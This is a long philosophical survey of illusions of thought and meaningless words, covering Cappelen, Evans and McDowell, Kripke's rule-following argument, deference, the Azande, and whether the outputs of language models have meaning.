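Manish Oza and Bogucki both try to explain this as a kind of pretence. Children who read in a fairy tale that a pot drank coffee can work out that it should be less thirsty afterwards. They can do this by pretending that the sentence about the pot has a content when it has none. Bogucki adds that once we stop pretending, we have to give up any conclusions we reached this way. This may be a good account of fairy tales, but people who are taken in by nonsense don't know that they are pretending. Oza allows for this, because he thinks people can pretend without intending to. But it is hard to see how unintended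 pretence differs from the illusion it is supposed to explain.

Ofra Magidor defends a simpler view, that "Caesar is a prime number" makes sense but is false in every possible world, just as "There is a largest prime" is. This seems better than the austere view, since it is natural to say that Caesar was a man and therefore not a prime number, which could hardly be true if "Caesar is a prime number" were nonsense. Cappelen also finds her view convincing. If Magidor is right, Heidegger's invented verb is a better example of possible nonsense than Carnap's sentence about Caesar.

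### What would the false belief be?

Some philosophers think that illusions of thought are impossible. Cappelen discusses an argument inspired by one that Boghossian had presented in conversation, without endorsing it:

1. Anyone who has an illusion of thought has a false belief about their own thinking.
2. That belief is of the form "I was thinking that *p*", where *p* is what they seemed to be thinking.
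3. But in an illusion of thought there is no content for "*p*" to express.
4. So "I was thinking that *p*" has no content either, and cannot be false.
5. So there are no illusions of thought.

Cappelen's main reply is that the second step is wrong. After the woman has the mental event that seems to her to be a thought, she can single out that event and believe "That was a thought." This belief has content because the event really happened, and the belief is false if the event had no content. She could also believe "I was thinking something about a man." Neither belief contains the words "that man", so it doesn't matter that those words referred to nobody.

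The first step is doubtful too. A straight stick looks bent in water even to people who know it is straight. Similarly, something might seem to be a thought to someone who has learned not to trust the appearance. Cappelen compares this with the illusion of a dagger, which someone can have without believing there is a dagger.

Gerken argues that a regress follows if the woman's false belief is that there is a thought with a certain content. There is no such thought for the belief to refer to, so the belief must be another illusion, which we would have to explain by a belief about that belief, and so on. But a belief that something of a certain kind exists does not need to refer to anything. The belief that there is a planet inside Mercury's orbit is false but still has content, as even Evans and McDowell can accept. The regress is therefore a problem only for someone who thinks that every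 failure of reference produces an illusion. Cappelen avoids it anyway, since "That was a thought" refers to an event that happened.

Young children and chimpanzees provide a better objection to the first step than to the view itself. They can be fooled by appearances, but Gerken cites studies indicating that they have no concept of belief. If so, they cannot falsely believe that they are thinking. That does not mean they must be thinking. A chimpanzee that hallucinates a banana might fail to have a thought about a particular banana without having any belief about whether it had one. We would then need another explanation of why it reaches out.

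### Why people act

In the argument about ghosts and the ether, Segal claimed that we can explain what people do only by crediting them with thoughts. Åsa Wikforss makes a related objection. A thought seems available to the person, who reasons with it and acts on it. If there is no thought, there is no reasoning either, and the usual explanation of the action fails.

Cappelen accepts that people can be wrong about whether they are reasoning, but argues that we can still explain what they do. Suppose Heidegger wrote a nonsensical sentence. He believed that a certain mental event was a thought, wanted to communicate that thought, and believed that the sentence expressed it. These attitudes can all have content, and together they explain why he wrote the sentence.

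This works because Heidegger's action was to produce words. It would work less well if the woman held out a hat to the small green man. "That was a thought" does not explain why she held out a hat, or why she held it towards the wall. But she also believes that somebody on the wall is bald, and perhaps that bald people get cold. The place on the wall is real, so she can think about it, and her false belief that a man is there explains what she does. Similarly, the chimpanzee might reach out because it believes there is a banana in a certain place.

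Gerken could reply that the woman's brain may be doing just what it would do if she saw a real man, so it is strange to explain the same movement in two different ways. But Evans and McDowell can explain the movement in both cases by her belief that somebody on the wall is bald, which she would still have if the man were real. If he were real, her thought about that particular man would also help to explain how she managed to give *him* the hat.

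The objection is much stronger if people apply the idea of an illusion of thought to kinds, as some externalists did with Dry Earth. Gerken imagines that Sally believes there are unicorns in Kashmir. This is very different from believing there are gnomes there, and it might lead her to bring different equipment. She can also infer that there is something in Kashmir. If she had no belief about unicorns, but only believed that she had one, we would have to say she reasoned "I think that there are unicorns in Kashmir, so there is something in Kashmir." That argument is bad, even though Sally's actual inference is good. Similarly, a child who is afraid of a monster under the bed doesn't merely believe that he fears one.

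A defender of illusions of thought could say that Sally is really thinking of horses with one horn. That would explain her behaviour, but she would then have an ordinary false belief, not an illusion of thought. So the objection from reasoning and action succeeds against illusions about unicorns and monsters, but not against Evans and McDowell's claim about the woman and the wall.

How strongly this objection counts against Carnap depends on what sort of reasoning people do with the words. Someone who hears that all bandersnatches are frumious, and that a bandersnatch is in the garden, can conclude that something frumious is in the garden without knowing what either word means. Such reasoning is poor evidence of content because it depends only on the form of the sentences. There is better evidence when people also know what would count for or against a claim, as the chemists did with phlogiston.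 Showing that readers have this knowledge is therefore a better defense of a text against the charge of nonsense than showing that they draw conclusions from it.

### Is there a third choice?

Gerken thinks externalists have wrongly supposed they must choose between illusions and descriptions. Jessica Brown, for example, presents these as the two accounts available when someone's words refer to nothing. Gerken proposes a third account, that in many such cases people have a false thought that contains no description. The main support comes from deference, as in the story of Annika, who picks up the concept of phlogiston from local scientists.

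The woman cannot have picked up "that man" from anybody else. Gerken accepts that cases like hers may need special treatment, but suggests that a person who hallucinates an apple and thinks "That apple is red" might be having the same type of thought as someone who sees one. This fits Burge's view that a perceptual belief has a general part, which the thinker applies to something in the surroundings, and that without this application it is neither true nor false.

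A person who sees a man and a person who hallucinates one plausibly have something like this in common. But the woman would also have had it if she had seen the twin brother, and then different facts would have made her thought true. So what the two people share does not determine what would make a thought true or false, which was also the objection to narrow content. Gerken does not offer a full account of such cases, and while he is right that externalists have a third choice about phlogiston, it is less clear that they have one about the small green man.

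### Knowing what one is thinking

People usually know what they are thinking without investigating. If someone asks the woman what is on her mind, she can answer without checking whether there is a man on the wall. Yet on Evans and McDowell's view, whether she is thinking "That man is bald" depends on whether a man is there.

Burge explained how externalists can allow for knowledge of this kind. Suppose I judge that I am now thinking that water is wet. I can't make this judgement without thinking that water is wet, so the judgement is true whenever I make it. My surroundings determine what I mean by "water", but they determine it in the same way for the thought and for my judgement about it. So I can't be thinking about the liquid on Twin Earth while judging that I am thinking about water.

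Burge's account rules out mistaking one content for another, but it does not guarantee that there is any content. If "That man is bald" expresses no thought, then "I am thinking that that man is bald" expresses no judgement, so there is no judgement to make itself true. Someone who has the woman's hallucination can't use the account to discover whether she is thinking. The account also supports Cappelen against the argument about false beliefs, because it gives us reason to expect that the false belief will not have the form "I am thinking that *p*".

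In *Reference Failure, Illusion of Thought and Self-Knowledge*, Morvarid (2013) examines what Brown calls the "illusion argument". It concerns whether people have privileged access to their own thoughts, meaning a way of knowing them that does not depend on investigating the world. Suppose that the woman sees a real man and thinks that he is bald. If she had been hallucinating, she would have been just as confident that she was having that thought. The general worry is that she therefore can't tell by reflection whether she is having a thought or only seems to be, and so doesn't know that she is having one.

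That conclusion follows only if knowing something requires being able to rule out every way of being wrong, and we don't usually require this. Someone can know that there is a zebra in a field without being able to rule out a painted mule, provided that nobody nearby is likely to have painted one. If hallucinations of small green men are rare, the woman can similarly know what she is thinking. But if she has taken a drug that often causes them, then even if she is seeing a real man this time, she may not know what she is thinking until she finds out whether the drug has worn off.

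This result is odd, and many people will take it as a reason to reject the view. It is not a problem for McDowell, because he denied that everything in a mind is open to reflection. The objection refutes the combined position that there are illusions of thought and that people can always tell by reflection whether they are thinking, but it does not refute the first claim alone.

### If thinking is an experience

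Pitt (2024), in *The Quality of Thought*, defends a form of internalism that leaves much less room for error. He holds that conscious thinking is an experience, as different from seeing and hearing as they are from each other, and that the content of a thought is simply what this experience is like. His main argument is about self-knowledge:

1. People can tell which conscious thoughts they are having by introspection, without inferring it from anything else.
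2. They could not do this unless each type of conscious thought had its own distinctive experience.
3. So each type of conscious thought has its own distinctive experience.

Pitt argues that there must be an experience of what the words mean, as well as of hearing them in one's head, because people can hear sentences in their heads without understanding them. The singer who learned a Finnish song by ear can do this. To explain how people know the contents of their thoughts, Pitt identifies the content with this experience of meaning.

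Pitt then compares errors about thoughts with errors in perception. A dry road can look wet because the experience is of the road that causes it, however that road looks. Someone making a similar error about a thought would be thinking that cats are finicky but seem to themselves to be thinking that cats are feline. Pitt thinks this is impossible because the person would need some connection with the thought about finicky cats that did not depend on how their thinking seemed to them, and there is no such connection.

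Pitt also asks us to imagine hallucinating a baboon in a party hat. While we blink, an identical real baboon appears in the right place and starts to cause the same activity in our brains. He holds that our experience is of the same kind as before, but is now an experience of something. Presumably he would also say that if a real man appeared on the wall, the woman's thought would have the same content as before but would now refer to someone.

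But suppose that the real man has a full head of hair. Her earlier thought was not about him, so his hair could not have made it false, but her later thought is about him and is false because of his hair. Something that matters to the truth of her thoughts has changed, although nothing in her experience has. Pitt can say that the reference has changed but the content has not. He may use the word "content" this way, but then Evans and McDowell could agree that she has a content in his sense while denying that she has one that would make her thought true or false.

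Pitt's view implies that anyone who seems to be thinking is thinking, if "seems" means that the person is having an experience of a meaning. But Pitt distinguishes an experience from a judgement about it, and he accepts that people can misjudge what they are thinking because they are distracted or confused. A tired reader might hear the words of a difficult book in his head, find them familiar, and judge that he has understood them when he had no experience of their meaning. So if Pitt is right, some of Heidegger's readers could be having an illusion of thought, although the woman is not.

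The second step of Pitt's argument assumes that only a distinctive experience could explain how people know their thoughts, but Burge's account offers another explanation for at least some of this knowledge. Others, such as Peter Carruthers, argue that particular episodes of thinking are always unconscious, which would leave no conscious thoughts to experience. Pitt considers this a desperate move. Anyone persuaded by the Twin Earth thought experiment must also disagree with Pitt, since its two speakers have the same experiences, though Pitt rejects the thought experiment.

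### Mistaken about the man, but not about the thought

Aasen agrees with Evans and McDowell that some thoughts are object-dependent, but denies that this leads to illusions of thought. *Object-Dependent Thought Without Illusion* (2017) argues that someone who unknowingly hallucinates, and tries to think about what they seem to see, is not deceived about what their own mind is doing. On the account in the earlier thesis, this person does have an object-dependent thought, about an object that exists partly because their mind is directed at it in that very episode of thinking.

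This would preserve people's knowledge of their own thoughts. Aasen still accepts a kind of disjunctivism, because a thought about such an object is different from a thought about a man. But Aasen disagrees with Evans and McDowell, who supposed that it is a failed attempt at a thought about a man.

The proposal is similar to Salmon's view that Le Verrier created a mythical planet by making a mistake, and some of the same doubts apply. An object that depends on the woman's thinking presumably has no head, so it is hard to see how it could be bald, or how it could have failed to be bald. Object-dependence also becomes a weak requirement if thinkers can help to bring an object into existence whenever there isn't one already. McDowell wanted thoughts to depend on the world partly to explain how they could be about it, and an object that the thinker helps to make doesn't seem to explain this.

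### Acts of thinking that have no content

Most of these philosophers assume that if there was no content, the woman was not thinking. Keller and Keller (2021), in *Saying Nothing and Thinking Nothing*, defend illusions of thought without assuming this. They distinguish the act of thinking from its content. People who write or speak nonsense really do write or speak. Similarly, someone who thinks nonsense really does think, but the act of thinking has no content.

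Their account relies on the hypothesis that people think in an inner language, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor defended. On this hypothesis, to believe something is to have a sentence of that language stored in the right way. This supports the idea that there are illusions of thought. Everyone accepts that a written sentence can look meaningful but lack content. If thinking also uses sentences, it would be surprising if they could never be empty, or if people could always tell when they were. Weber (2022), reviewing *Non-Being*, the collection in which the essay appeared, reports their conclusion that people know what they are thinking but do not always know what, if anything, they are thinking about.

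The account also helps to explain behaviour. Two inner sentences can affect what a person does in different ways even if neither has any content, just as two keys can open different doors although neither is about anything. The account doesn't require everyone who acts on an empty thought to have beliefs about their own mind, so it could apply to children and animals.

Bogucki objects that a sentence with no content cannot be translated into an inner language, since a translation is supposed to preserve content. The Kellers could answer that people sometimes store a word by its sound, as someone might who picked up "aichtuwo" without knowing any chemistry. Bogucki's other objection is more serious. The Kellers count "Witches cast spells" as a defective sentence, but people who accepted it concluded that witches were dangerous and that they should avoid them. An inner sentence with no content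 could cause these people to stay away from their neighbours, but it could not give them a reason to. It is much more natural to say that they falsely believed some people had magical powers, and that this belief gave them a reason, though a bad one.

So the Kellers' account is more plausible for words that people repeat but can't explain. The anthropologist Dan Sperber imagined a schoolboy who accepts that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches because his teacher said so. The boy doesn't know what a synecdoche is, and he couldn't find out by examining his own thoughts. François Recanati suggests that the boy has an inner word that means whatever the teacher means by "synecdoche". If the teacher understands the word, the boy's belief has a content, although he can't say what it is. If the teacher also picked up the word without understanding it, the content has to come from somebody else.

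## Can a community's practice separate real content from apparent content?

The schoolboy who repeats "synecdoche" can ask his teacher what it means, and the teacher can look it up. Perhaps people who can't tell by reflection whether a word has content can usually find out from how others use it. Wittgenstein went further and argued that a word only one person could possibly understand would have no content.

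### The diary

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary about a recurring sensation. He concentrates on the sensation, writes "S", and means to write "S" again whenever it comes back. He can't define the sign in other words, and nobody else could ever learn what it stands for. Samuel Pepys wrote his diary in shorthand to keep his secrets, but it was not private in this sense, because other people eventually deciphered it.

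Suppose the diarist has a sensation a week later and writes "S" again. Whether he is right depends on what "S" means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* distinguishes two answers he might give. One is that "S" means the sort of sensation he is having now. But then he can't be wrong, because "S" would have fit any sensation he had. Wittgenstein comments that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and concludes that it makes no sense here to speak of being right.

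The diarist might say instead that "S" means the sensation he named last week. On the encyclopedia's reading, Wittgenstein's reply is that last week's ceremony may not have given "S" a meaning to remember. If the sensation was a sharp pain in the left knee, concentrating on it did not determine whether "S" would also apply to a dull pain in that knee, or to a sharp one in the elbow. An ordinary speaker could explain that "S" is for sharp pains, but the diarist can't use "sharp" and "pain", because they belong to a language he shares with other people. If he relies on recalling what he meant, he is like someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that its reports are true. Many readers thought Wittgenstein's reply was only that the diarist might misremember the sensation. That would be a weak reply, because everybody relies on memory for the meanings of public words too.

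Wittgenstein then supposes the diarist discovers that his blood pressure rises whenever he writes "S". The sign is now useful, and a pressure gauge can show that he was wrong to write it. But "S" now means something like "the feeling I get when my blood pressure rises", which anybody could understand. It makes no difference whether the sensation is really the same each time.

Someone could still argue that sensations come in natural kinds, and that "S" stood for one of them whether or not the diarist could tell which. As Cappelen notes, David Lewis appealed to naturalness to explain how words get their content. But this argument gives up the idea that the diarist gave the sign a meaning just by concentrating. The diarist also could not tell whether there was a suitable kind, so his confidence would not be evidence that "S" meant anything.

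### Plus and quus

In a 1982 book, Kripke extended the worry from private signs to every word. He presented the argument as one that had struck him when he read Wittgenstein, and doubted that Wittgenstein would have approved of how he put it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains his main example. Imagine a woman who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Somebody now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because in the past she used "plus" to mean a different function, quus:

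*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and that the woman remembers her past perfectly. But all her past answers fit plus and quus equally well, so he asks what fact about her made it true that she meant plus.

She might say that she had in mind a general method of counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But she has only ever counted small heaps, so the sceptic can ask whether by "count" she meant something that gives 5 for large ones. Wittgenstein's second arrow, drawn to explain the first, could be misread in the same way. She might say instead that she was always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that some numbers are too long for her to finish reading before she dies, so she has no disposition to add them correctly. People are also disposed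 to make mistakes. A man who regularly forgets to carry gives answers that are wrong only because he still means plus.

Kripke thinks every such reply fails. If meaning something requires a fact of the kind the sceptic asked for, nobody has ever meant anything, and the sceptic's own words are meaningless too. Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable". The solution he finds in Wittgenstein is to ask when people may say that someone means plus, and what use it is to them to say so, instead of asking what makes it true. They may say so if the person's answers agree with theirs often enough. This is useful because a shopper who asks for five red apples can then count on the grocer to hand over five. Someone considered in isolation can only do whatever comes naturally, but a community can correct its members, which seems to provide the difference between being right and seeming right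 that the diarist lacked.

### Can everybody be wrong?

Simon Blackburn replied that a community has the same problem on a larger scale. All the sums that people have done also fit some function that differs from addition in cases nobody has worked out yet. And if whatever seems right to everybody is right, the community is no better off than the diarist. John McDowell made a similar objection. As Marie McGinn explains his view, we ordinarily think that whether a word applies in a new case does not depend on our approval. If the community's responses decided this, McDowell argued, nobody would mean anything by their words.

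Kripke had denied that nearly everyone's giving the answer 125 makes it correct by definition. Wright (1984) stresses that neither Wittgenstein nor Kripke's version of him puts the lone speaker and the community in the same predicament. People compare Jones's answers with their own, but nobody compares the whole community's answers with those of a larger one. This difference protects Kripke's solution from the objection, but only by making the solution a description of when people treat one another as meaning something, which doesn't settle whether a word they share really has content.

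Communities sometimes discover that everyone in them has been wrong. In 1873 William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places, and people accepted his figures for about seventy years. In the 1940s D. F. Ferguson calculated π from a different formula, by rules that Shanks would also have accepted, and found that Shanks's figures went wrong at the 528th place. So agreement about the digits did not make them correct, although mathematicians did have to agree about what counts as calculating.

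This fits McDowell's own view fairly well. He holds that people learn to follow rules by joining a custom, and can then follow a signpost without first choosing an interpretation of it. *Recognizing the Ground that Lies before us as Ground* takes seriously the objection that this brings back platonism, roughly the idea that a rule somehow settles every future case by itself. McDowell thinks it is only common sense that 68 + 57 was 125 before anybody worked it out, and he thinks the demand for an explanation rests on a misunderstanding. This may not satisfy readers who found the sceptic's question compelling, but McDowell is surely right that we need a standard everybody could fail to meet.

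It is less clear that a custom needs more than one person. Someone who has lived alone on an island since birth might scratch a mark on trees with poisonous berries. If he eats from an unmarked tree and falls ill, he can realise that he failed to mark it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wittgenstein's argument gives no reason to rule out such a person, because he lives in a world independent of his impressions. The diarist had only his own impression as evidence of whether he was right. Other people correct our use of most words, but physical effects such as illness can also reveal a mistake.

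### Words on loan

Burge's patient, who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, differs from the diarist. He already knows a good deal about arthritis, such as that it stiffens the joints and that cancer is worse. When his doctor corrects him, he gives up his belief and asks what else could be wrong with his leg. If he had used "arthritis" to mean whatever he was inclined to call arthritis, he would have had no mistaken belief to give up.

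Burge accepted that the patient might also have had a false belief about the word "arthritis", but denied that this could replace his false belief about arthritis itself. This seems right, because someone who worries that his arthritis has spread is worrying about his health rather than the meaning of a word.

Deference has limits, however. Burge imagined someone who thinks "orangutan" means a fruit drink. If this person says he had an orangutan for breakfast, we should not conclude that he believes he drank an ape. So a person needs some grasp of a word before other people's usage can fix what he thinks when he uses it, and Burge gave no exact rule for how much.

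Evans described in more detail how names pass from one person to another. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) explains Evans's distinction between the producers and the consumers of a name. Producers have dealings with the bearer and can recognise it, so they can add to what people say about it. Consumers know the name only through other people. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle" and depends on people who met him. Consumers' statements are about Aristotle because the producers had dealings with him, not because he fits the statements, so they can be about him even if some of them are false.

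Evans thought it was easy to become a consumer of a name, but harder to think about its bearer. In one example, someone in a pub overhears a conversation about a certain Louis and asks, "What did Louis do then?" If the others are discussing Louis XIII, it is natural to say that the question is about Louis XIII. But Evans came to hold that a speaker who can't distinguish a name's bearer from everybody else can use the name to refer to that person without being able to think about them.

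Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, replies with the example of a first lecture on David Hume. If Evans were right, some of the students' essays might refer to Hume without expressing any thoughts about him, and a teacher would struggle to tell which. The example is convincing about the students, who have at least learned that Hume was a philosopher, but less so about the schoolboy, who doesn't know what sort of thing a synecdoche is. Sainsbury allows for some cases like the schoolboy's. Someone who follows a friend's advice about when to utter a sentence in a foreign language may say what the sentence means without thinking it.

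Consumers can't tell from the conversation around them whether a name has a bearer. A newspaper reader in 1870 could learn "Vulcan" as easily as "Neptune", and astronomers could correct the reader's mistakes about the orbit of either. The astronomers acted as producers of both names, but they had no dealings with Vulcan because there was no such planet. In Sainsbury's example, a couple call the daughter they hope for "Jane" and talk about painting Jane's room, but the woman never becomes pregnant. When they give up hope, they change their minds about whether there will be a Jane, but they do not change what the name means. So two people can use a name consistently, and for a purpose, even if it has never had a bearer.

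### Turkeys and guinea fowl

Evans also wanted to explain how a name could change its reference by accident. According to a story he made famous, Marco Polo heard the name "Madagascar" from people who used it for a place on the African mainland, and mistakenly applied it to the island. Polo intended to use the name as they did, but it came to refer to the island. Sainsbury denies that any name changed its reference. On his view, Polo failed to join the existing practice and unknowingly started another, with a new name that sounded the same. In the same way, "David" is one name when it refers to David Hume and another when it refers to David Kaplan.

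That works well if the change happens in one step, but other changes are gradual. Europeans first used the word "turkey" for the guinea fowl, which reached western Europe through Turkey, and later for a bird from the Americas. For a time, what people said about turkeys was based partly on one bird and partly on the other. Cappelen reports that Evans held that the word referred to neither bird during this period, and that people who used it had illusions of thought. Eventually people stopped using the information about guinea fowl when they talked about turkeys, and the word referred to the American bird.

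If Evans was right, agreement is poor evidence of content. Farmers and cooks presumably bought and sold turkeys throughout this period and corrected children who called ducks turkeys, and they would not have noticed that the word had stopped referring to anything.

But it seems better to say that people had not fully settled what "turkey" meant than that it meant nothing. A cook who said "That turkey is burning" was talking about the bird in the oven, whichever kind it was, and "Turkeys have feathers" would be true whichever bird the word referred to. The difficulty arises only with claims such as "Turkeys come from Africa", which is true of guinea fowl and false of the American bird. People would still have believed that all their claims about turkeys were true or false, and they would have been wrong about claims like this one.

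### Nothing to defer to

Cappelen looks for signs that should indicate failure on any good theory of meaning. Someone may introduce a term without naming anything, pointing to anything or having a suitable intention. People may also pass a term on without preserving its content. In either case, later speakers may have nothing to defer to.

François Recanati, once a prominent student of the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, thinks this happened to some of the terms that Lacan's followers use. He argues that the followers use the terms to mean whatever Lacan meant, but that Lacan did not mean anything by them. If so, thousands of people have written, read and refereed papers in which certain sentences have no content. They may still agree about which sentences to accept, and a newcomer can accept the wrong ones.

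Cappelen does not claim to have shown that Recanati is right about Lacan, which would take a lot of historical work. Even showing that Lacan meant nothing by his terms would not be enough to show that they lack content now, because a word can acquire content later, just as "turkey" acquired a settled reference. If analysts began to use one of Lacan's terms consistently for something they noticed in their patients, they could give it content that he never gave it.

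In Cappelen's other main example, speakers have too many people to defer to. Many philosophers call claims "intuitive" but do not mean what the word means in ordinary English. They can't say what they do mean, and defer to "the philosophical community". Cappelen argues that there is no single such community. Different groups of philosophers define the word differently, and they disagree about which claims are clearly intuitive and what the notion is for. So a philosopher who tries to think that it is intuitive that there are mountains in Switzerland may fail to have that thought. Cappelen compares this philosopher to someone who tries to use "Bob" for whoever it refers to in the community, when thousands of people, pets and companies are called Bob.

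The comparison with "Bob" is not entirely fair. People usually pick up the name in a particular conversation, which determines who they mean by it. Similarly, a philosophy student usually learns "intuitive" from particular teachers and books, and may be deferring to them without realising it. Cappelen's argument applies only to those who have picked up the word from several groups and have none of them in mind. Even their use may be more like "turkey" in its middle period, since some claims could be intuitive in every sense philosophers give the word.

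The conditions may also count too many uses as meaningless. David Chalmers thinks that philosophers often argue past each other because they use words such as "knowledge", "justice" and "free will" in different senses. Cappelen accepts that deferential uses of these words may also be at risk of being meaningless. But a student who says that it is unjust to punish the innocent seems to have said something, even if philosophers disagree about how to define justice. Cappelen treats the conditions only as some evidence that a use is meaningless, and they do not seem to show more than that.

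If Cappelen is right about any of these cases, careful people can talk nonsense through no fault of their own, because anyone learning a subject has to start by trusting experts and using their terms. Harry Frankfurt described the bullshitter as someone who does not care whether what he says is true, so a student of Lacan who cares a great deal about the truth is not a bullshitter, even if what he says is nonsense.

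### Witchcraft among the Azande

The Azande live in central Africa, where South Sudan, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among them in the late 1920s and published a book about their beliefs in 1937. The Azande thought of witchcraft as a substance in the bellies of certain people, who could use it to harm their neighbours from a distance, sometimes without knowing it. If a granary fell on people sitting in its shade, the Azande knew that termites had eaten through the supports. They blamed witchcraft to explain why it fell while those people were under it.

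The Azande had strict rules for finding out who had bewitched someone. They gave poison to a fowl and told the poison to kill it if a certain man was guilty. They then gave poison to a second fowl and told the poison to spare it if he was guilty. The verdict stood only if the two results agreed. A man who was sure that his neighbour had bewitched him could therefore turn out to be wrong, and everyone could agree that he was. If the verdict was guilty, someone would take a wing of the dead fowl to the accused man, who would blow water over it from his mouth and say that he meant no harm. Evans-Pritchard used the oracle to run his household while he lived there, and found it as satisfactory as any other method. But he concluded that witches, as the Azande conceived them, could not exist.

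In 1964 the British philosopher Peter Winch objected to Evans-Pritchard's claim that scientific ideas agree with objective reality and Zande ideas about witchcraft do not. Winch replied that what counts as agreeing with reality depends on the practice in which the question comes up, and that Evans-Pritchard was applying the standards of science. He also doubted that the Azande were trying to do anything like science. Their rites helped them live with misfortune and with one another's resentments, and the ceremony with the wing might well end a quarrel even if nobody was a witch.

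Winch's approach helps explain why the Azande did not worry about an apparent contradiction. They believed that sons inherit witchcraft from their fathers, and the members of a clan were related through the male line. So if one man was a witch, all the men of his clan would seem to be witches too. The Azande saw the point of this argument but did not accept the conclusion. Winch thought that a European who pressed them on it would be mistakenly treating their beliefs as a theory.

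Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher, replied that people can ask whether there are witches without first choosing a practice to ask it in. A modern sceptic who says that there are no witches is denying what King James VI of Scotland asserted. Otherwise, we could not translate James's statement into the sceptic's language as "There are witches." The same applies to the Azande. This argument is persuasive. Winch can say that we have mistranslated the Azande, but he uses the English word "witchcraft" himself to describe their beliefs.

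The Zande rules allowed for mistakes, but only of certain kinds. If the oracle contradicted itself, people could say that the poison was bad, that somebody had broken a taboo, or that witchcraft had interfered. Each explanation accounted for a particular wrong verdict without giving anyone a reason to doubt that there were witches. Ferguson could use the mathematicians' own rules to show that they had all been wrong about π, but it is hard to see how a Zande could have used the oracle to show that there was no witchcraft. So a practice can distinguish correct from incorrect accusations of witchcraft even though there are no witches.

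Rules for using a word do not guarantee that it has content, either. Children who count out "Eeny, meeny, miny, moe" will correct a friend who gets the words in the wrong order, but nobody thinks that "eeny" describes anything in the world. The Azande's word for witchcraft is different because their rules connected it with such things as bellies, fathers and sons, and accidents to neighbours. An accusation would be true only if a substance inside one man had harmed another from a distance. An outsider can understand this and deny it. The rule about inheritance may make the whole idea inconsistent, but an inconsistent idea can still have content, as the belief in a largest prime does.

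We need to ask separately whether a word has rules for its use, whether it has content, and whether anything falls under it. We can discover the rules by watching how speakers correct one another. To find out about content, we have to ask what would make their statements true. To find out whether anything falls under the word, we usually have to look at something other than the speakers.

The answer may still depend on which part of a belief we consider. The Azande sometimes cut open corpses to look for witchcraft, and sometimes found what they took to be it. Evans-Pritchard thought it was probably part of the intestine during digestion. If their word referred to whatever they found there, then the Azande were right that some people had witchcraft in their bellies, but wrong that it harmed anyone.

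## Do the words of a language model mean anything?

The schoolboy, the astronomers and the Azande all learned their words from other people. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get theirs from huge collections of text written by people. We can hardly judge whether a model's sentence "Vulcan is hot" has content before we know whether its sentence "Paris is in France" does. The sentence about Paris is the simpler case, because "Paris" and "France" refer to things that exist.

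### Predicting the next token

A language model is a network of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, its weight, that determines how strongly one unit affects another. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains how engineers train one. A program divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Given part of a passage, the network calculates how probable every possible next token is. After "To be or not to", it might give "be" the highest probability. An algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over texts that often contain trillions of words. Engineers then train the network further on sample answers and on people's rankings of its answers, so that it replies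 to questions instead of continuing them. To write a reply, the model picks a probable next token, adds it to the text so far and calculates again.

### Text, reference and thought

The question of whether a chatbot means anything combines three others: whether its text has content, whether the model refers to things, and whether the model thinks. A board at a railway station can show the 9.14 to Oxford as on time when it is late. The message is false, so it has content, but the board does not refer to the train as a guard does when he talks about it, and it has no thoughts about trains.

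People, too, can refer to something other than what their words refer to. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* gives the example of a neighbour who admires "that deerhound" when the dog is a wolfhound. The neighbour refers to the wolfhound, although the word "deerhound" applies only to another breed.

Something can also look like a sentence and have no content. An ant crawling across a beach might happen to leave a trail in the shape of "Paris is in France", and most philosophers agree that the trail means nothing. A photocopy of a page from an atlas means whatever the page does, even if the machine made the copy by accident. Much of the dispute is about whether a model's text is more like the trail or the photocopy. The answer matters to anyone who checks such text for errors. Baggio and Murphy point out in *On the referential capacity of language models* that if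 "Peano" in a model's biography of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano did not refer to him, we could not call the biography's mistakes false.

### Does text need somebody who means it?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, put a model's text with the ant's trail:

1. Words have content on a particular occasion only if whatever produces them has suitable intentions and beliefs about what they mean.
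2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So the text they produce has no content.

In their main example for the first step, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to mean that kind of bat. On that reading, her sentence would be true. But most people would judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant.

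They extend the point to unambiguous words, because any string of letters could have belonged to countless possible languages, and something has to connect a speaker with one of them. On their view, Sita's concept of the animal is enough to make this connection if it leads her to say "bat", even if she never thinks about the connection.

According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model has nothing comparable. Its tokens often don't match words or meaningful parts of words, and "bat" gets the same number whether the text is about animals or cricket. Engineers have trained similar networks on proteins and brain scans, and nothing in the numbers indicates that the numbers stand for language. If someone asks how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, Sita remembers which train stops nearby, while the model only calculates which tokens are likely to follow the question.

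The point about "bat" is weakened by the fact that only the starting number is always the same. Each layer of the network then adjusts the token's list of numbers to reflect the tokens around it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) describes how training pushes the numbers for "racket" one way near "tennis" and another way near "din", and cites evidence that models distinguish the senses of a word like this. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, Sita's intention is little more than one concept rather than another leading her to speak. A model can contain a state that plays a similar role, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to explain why this state is not a concept of bats.

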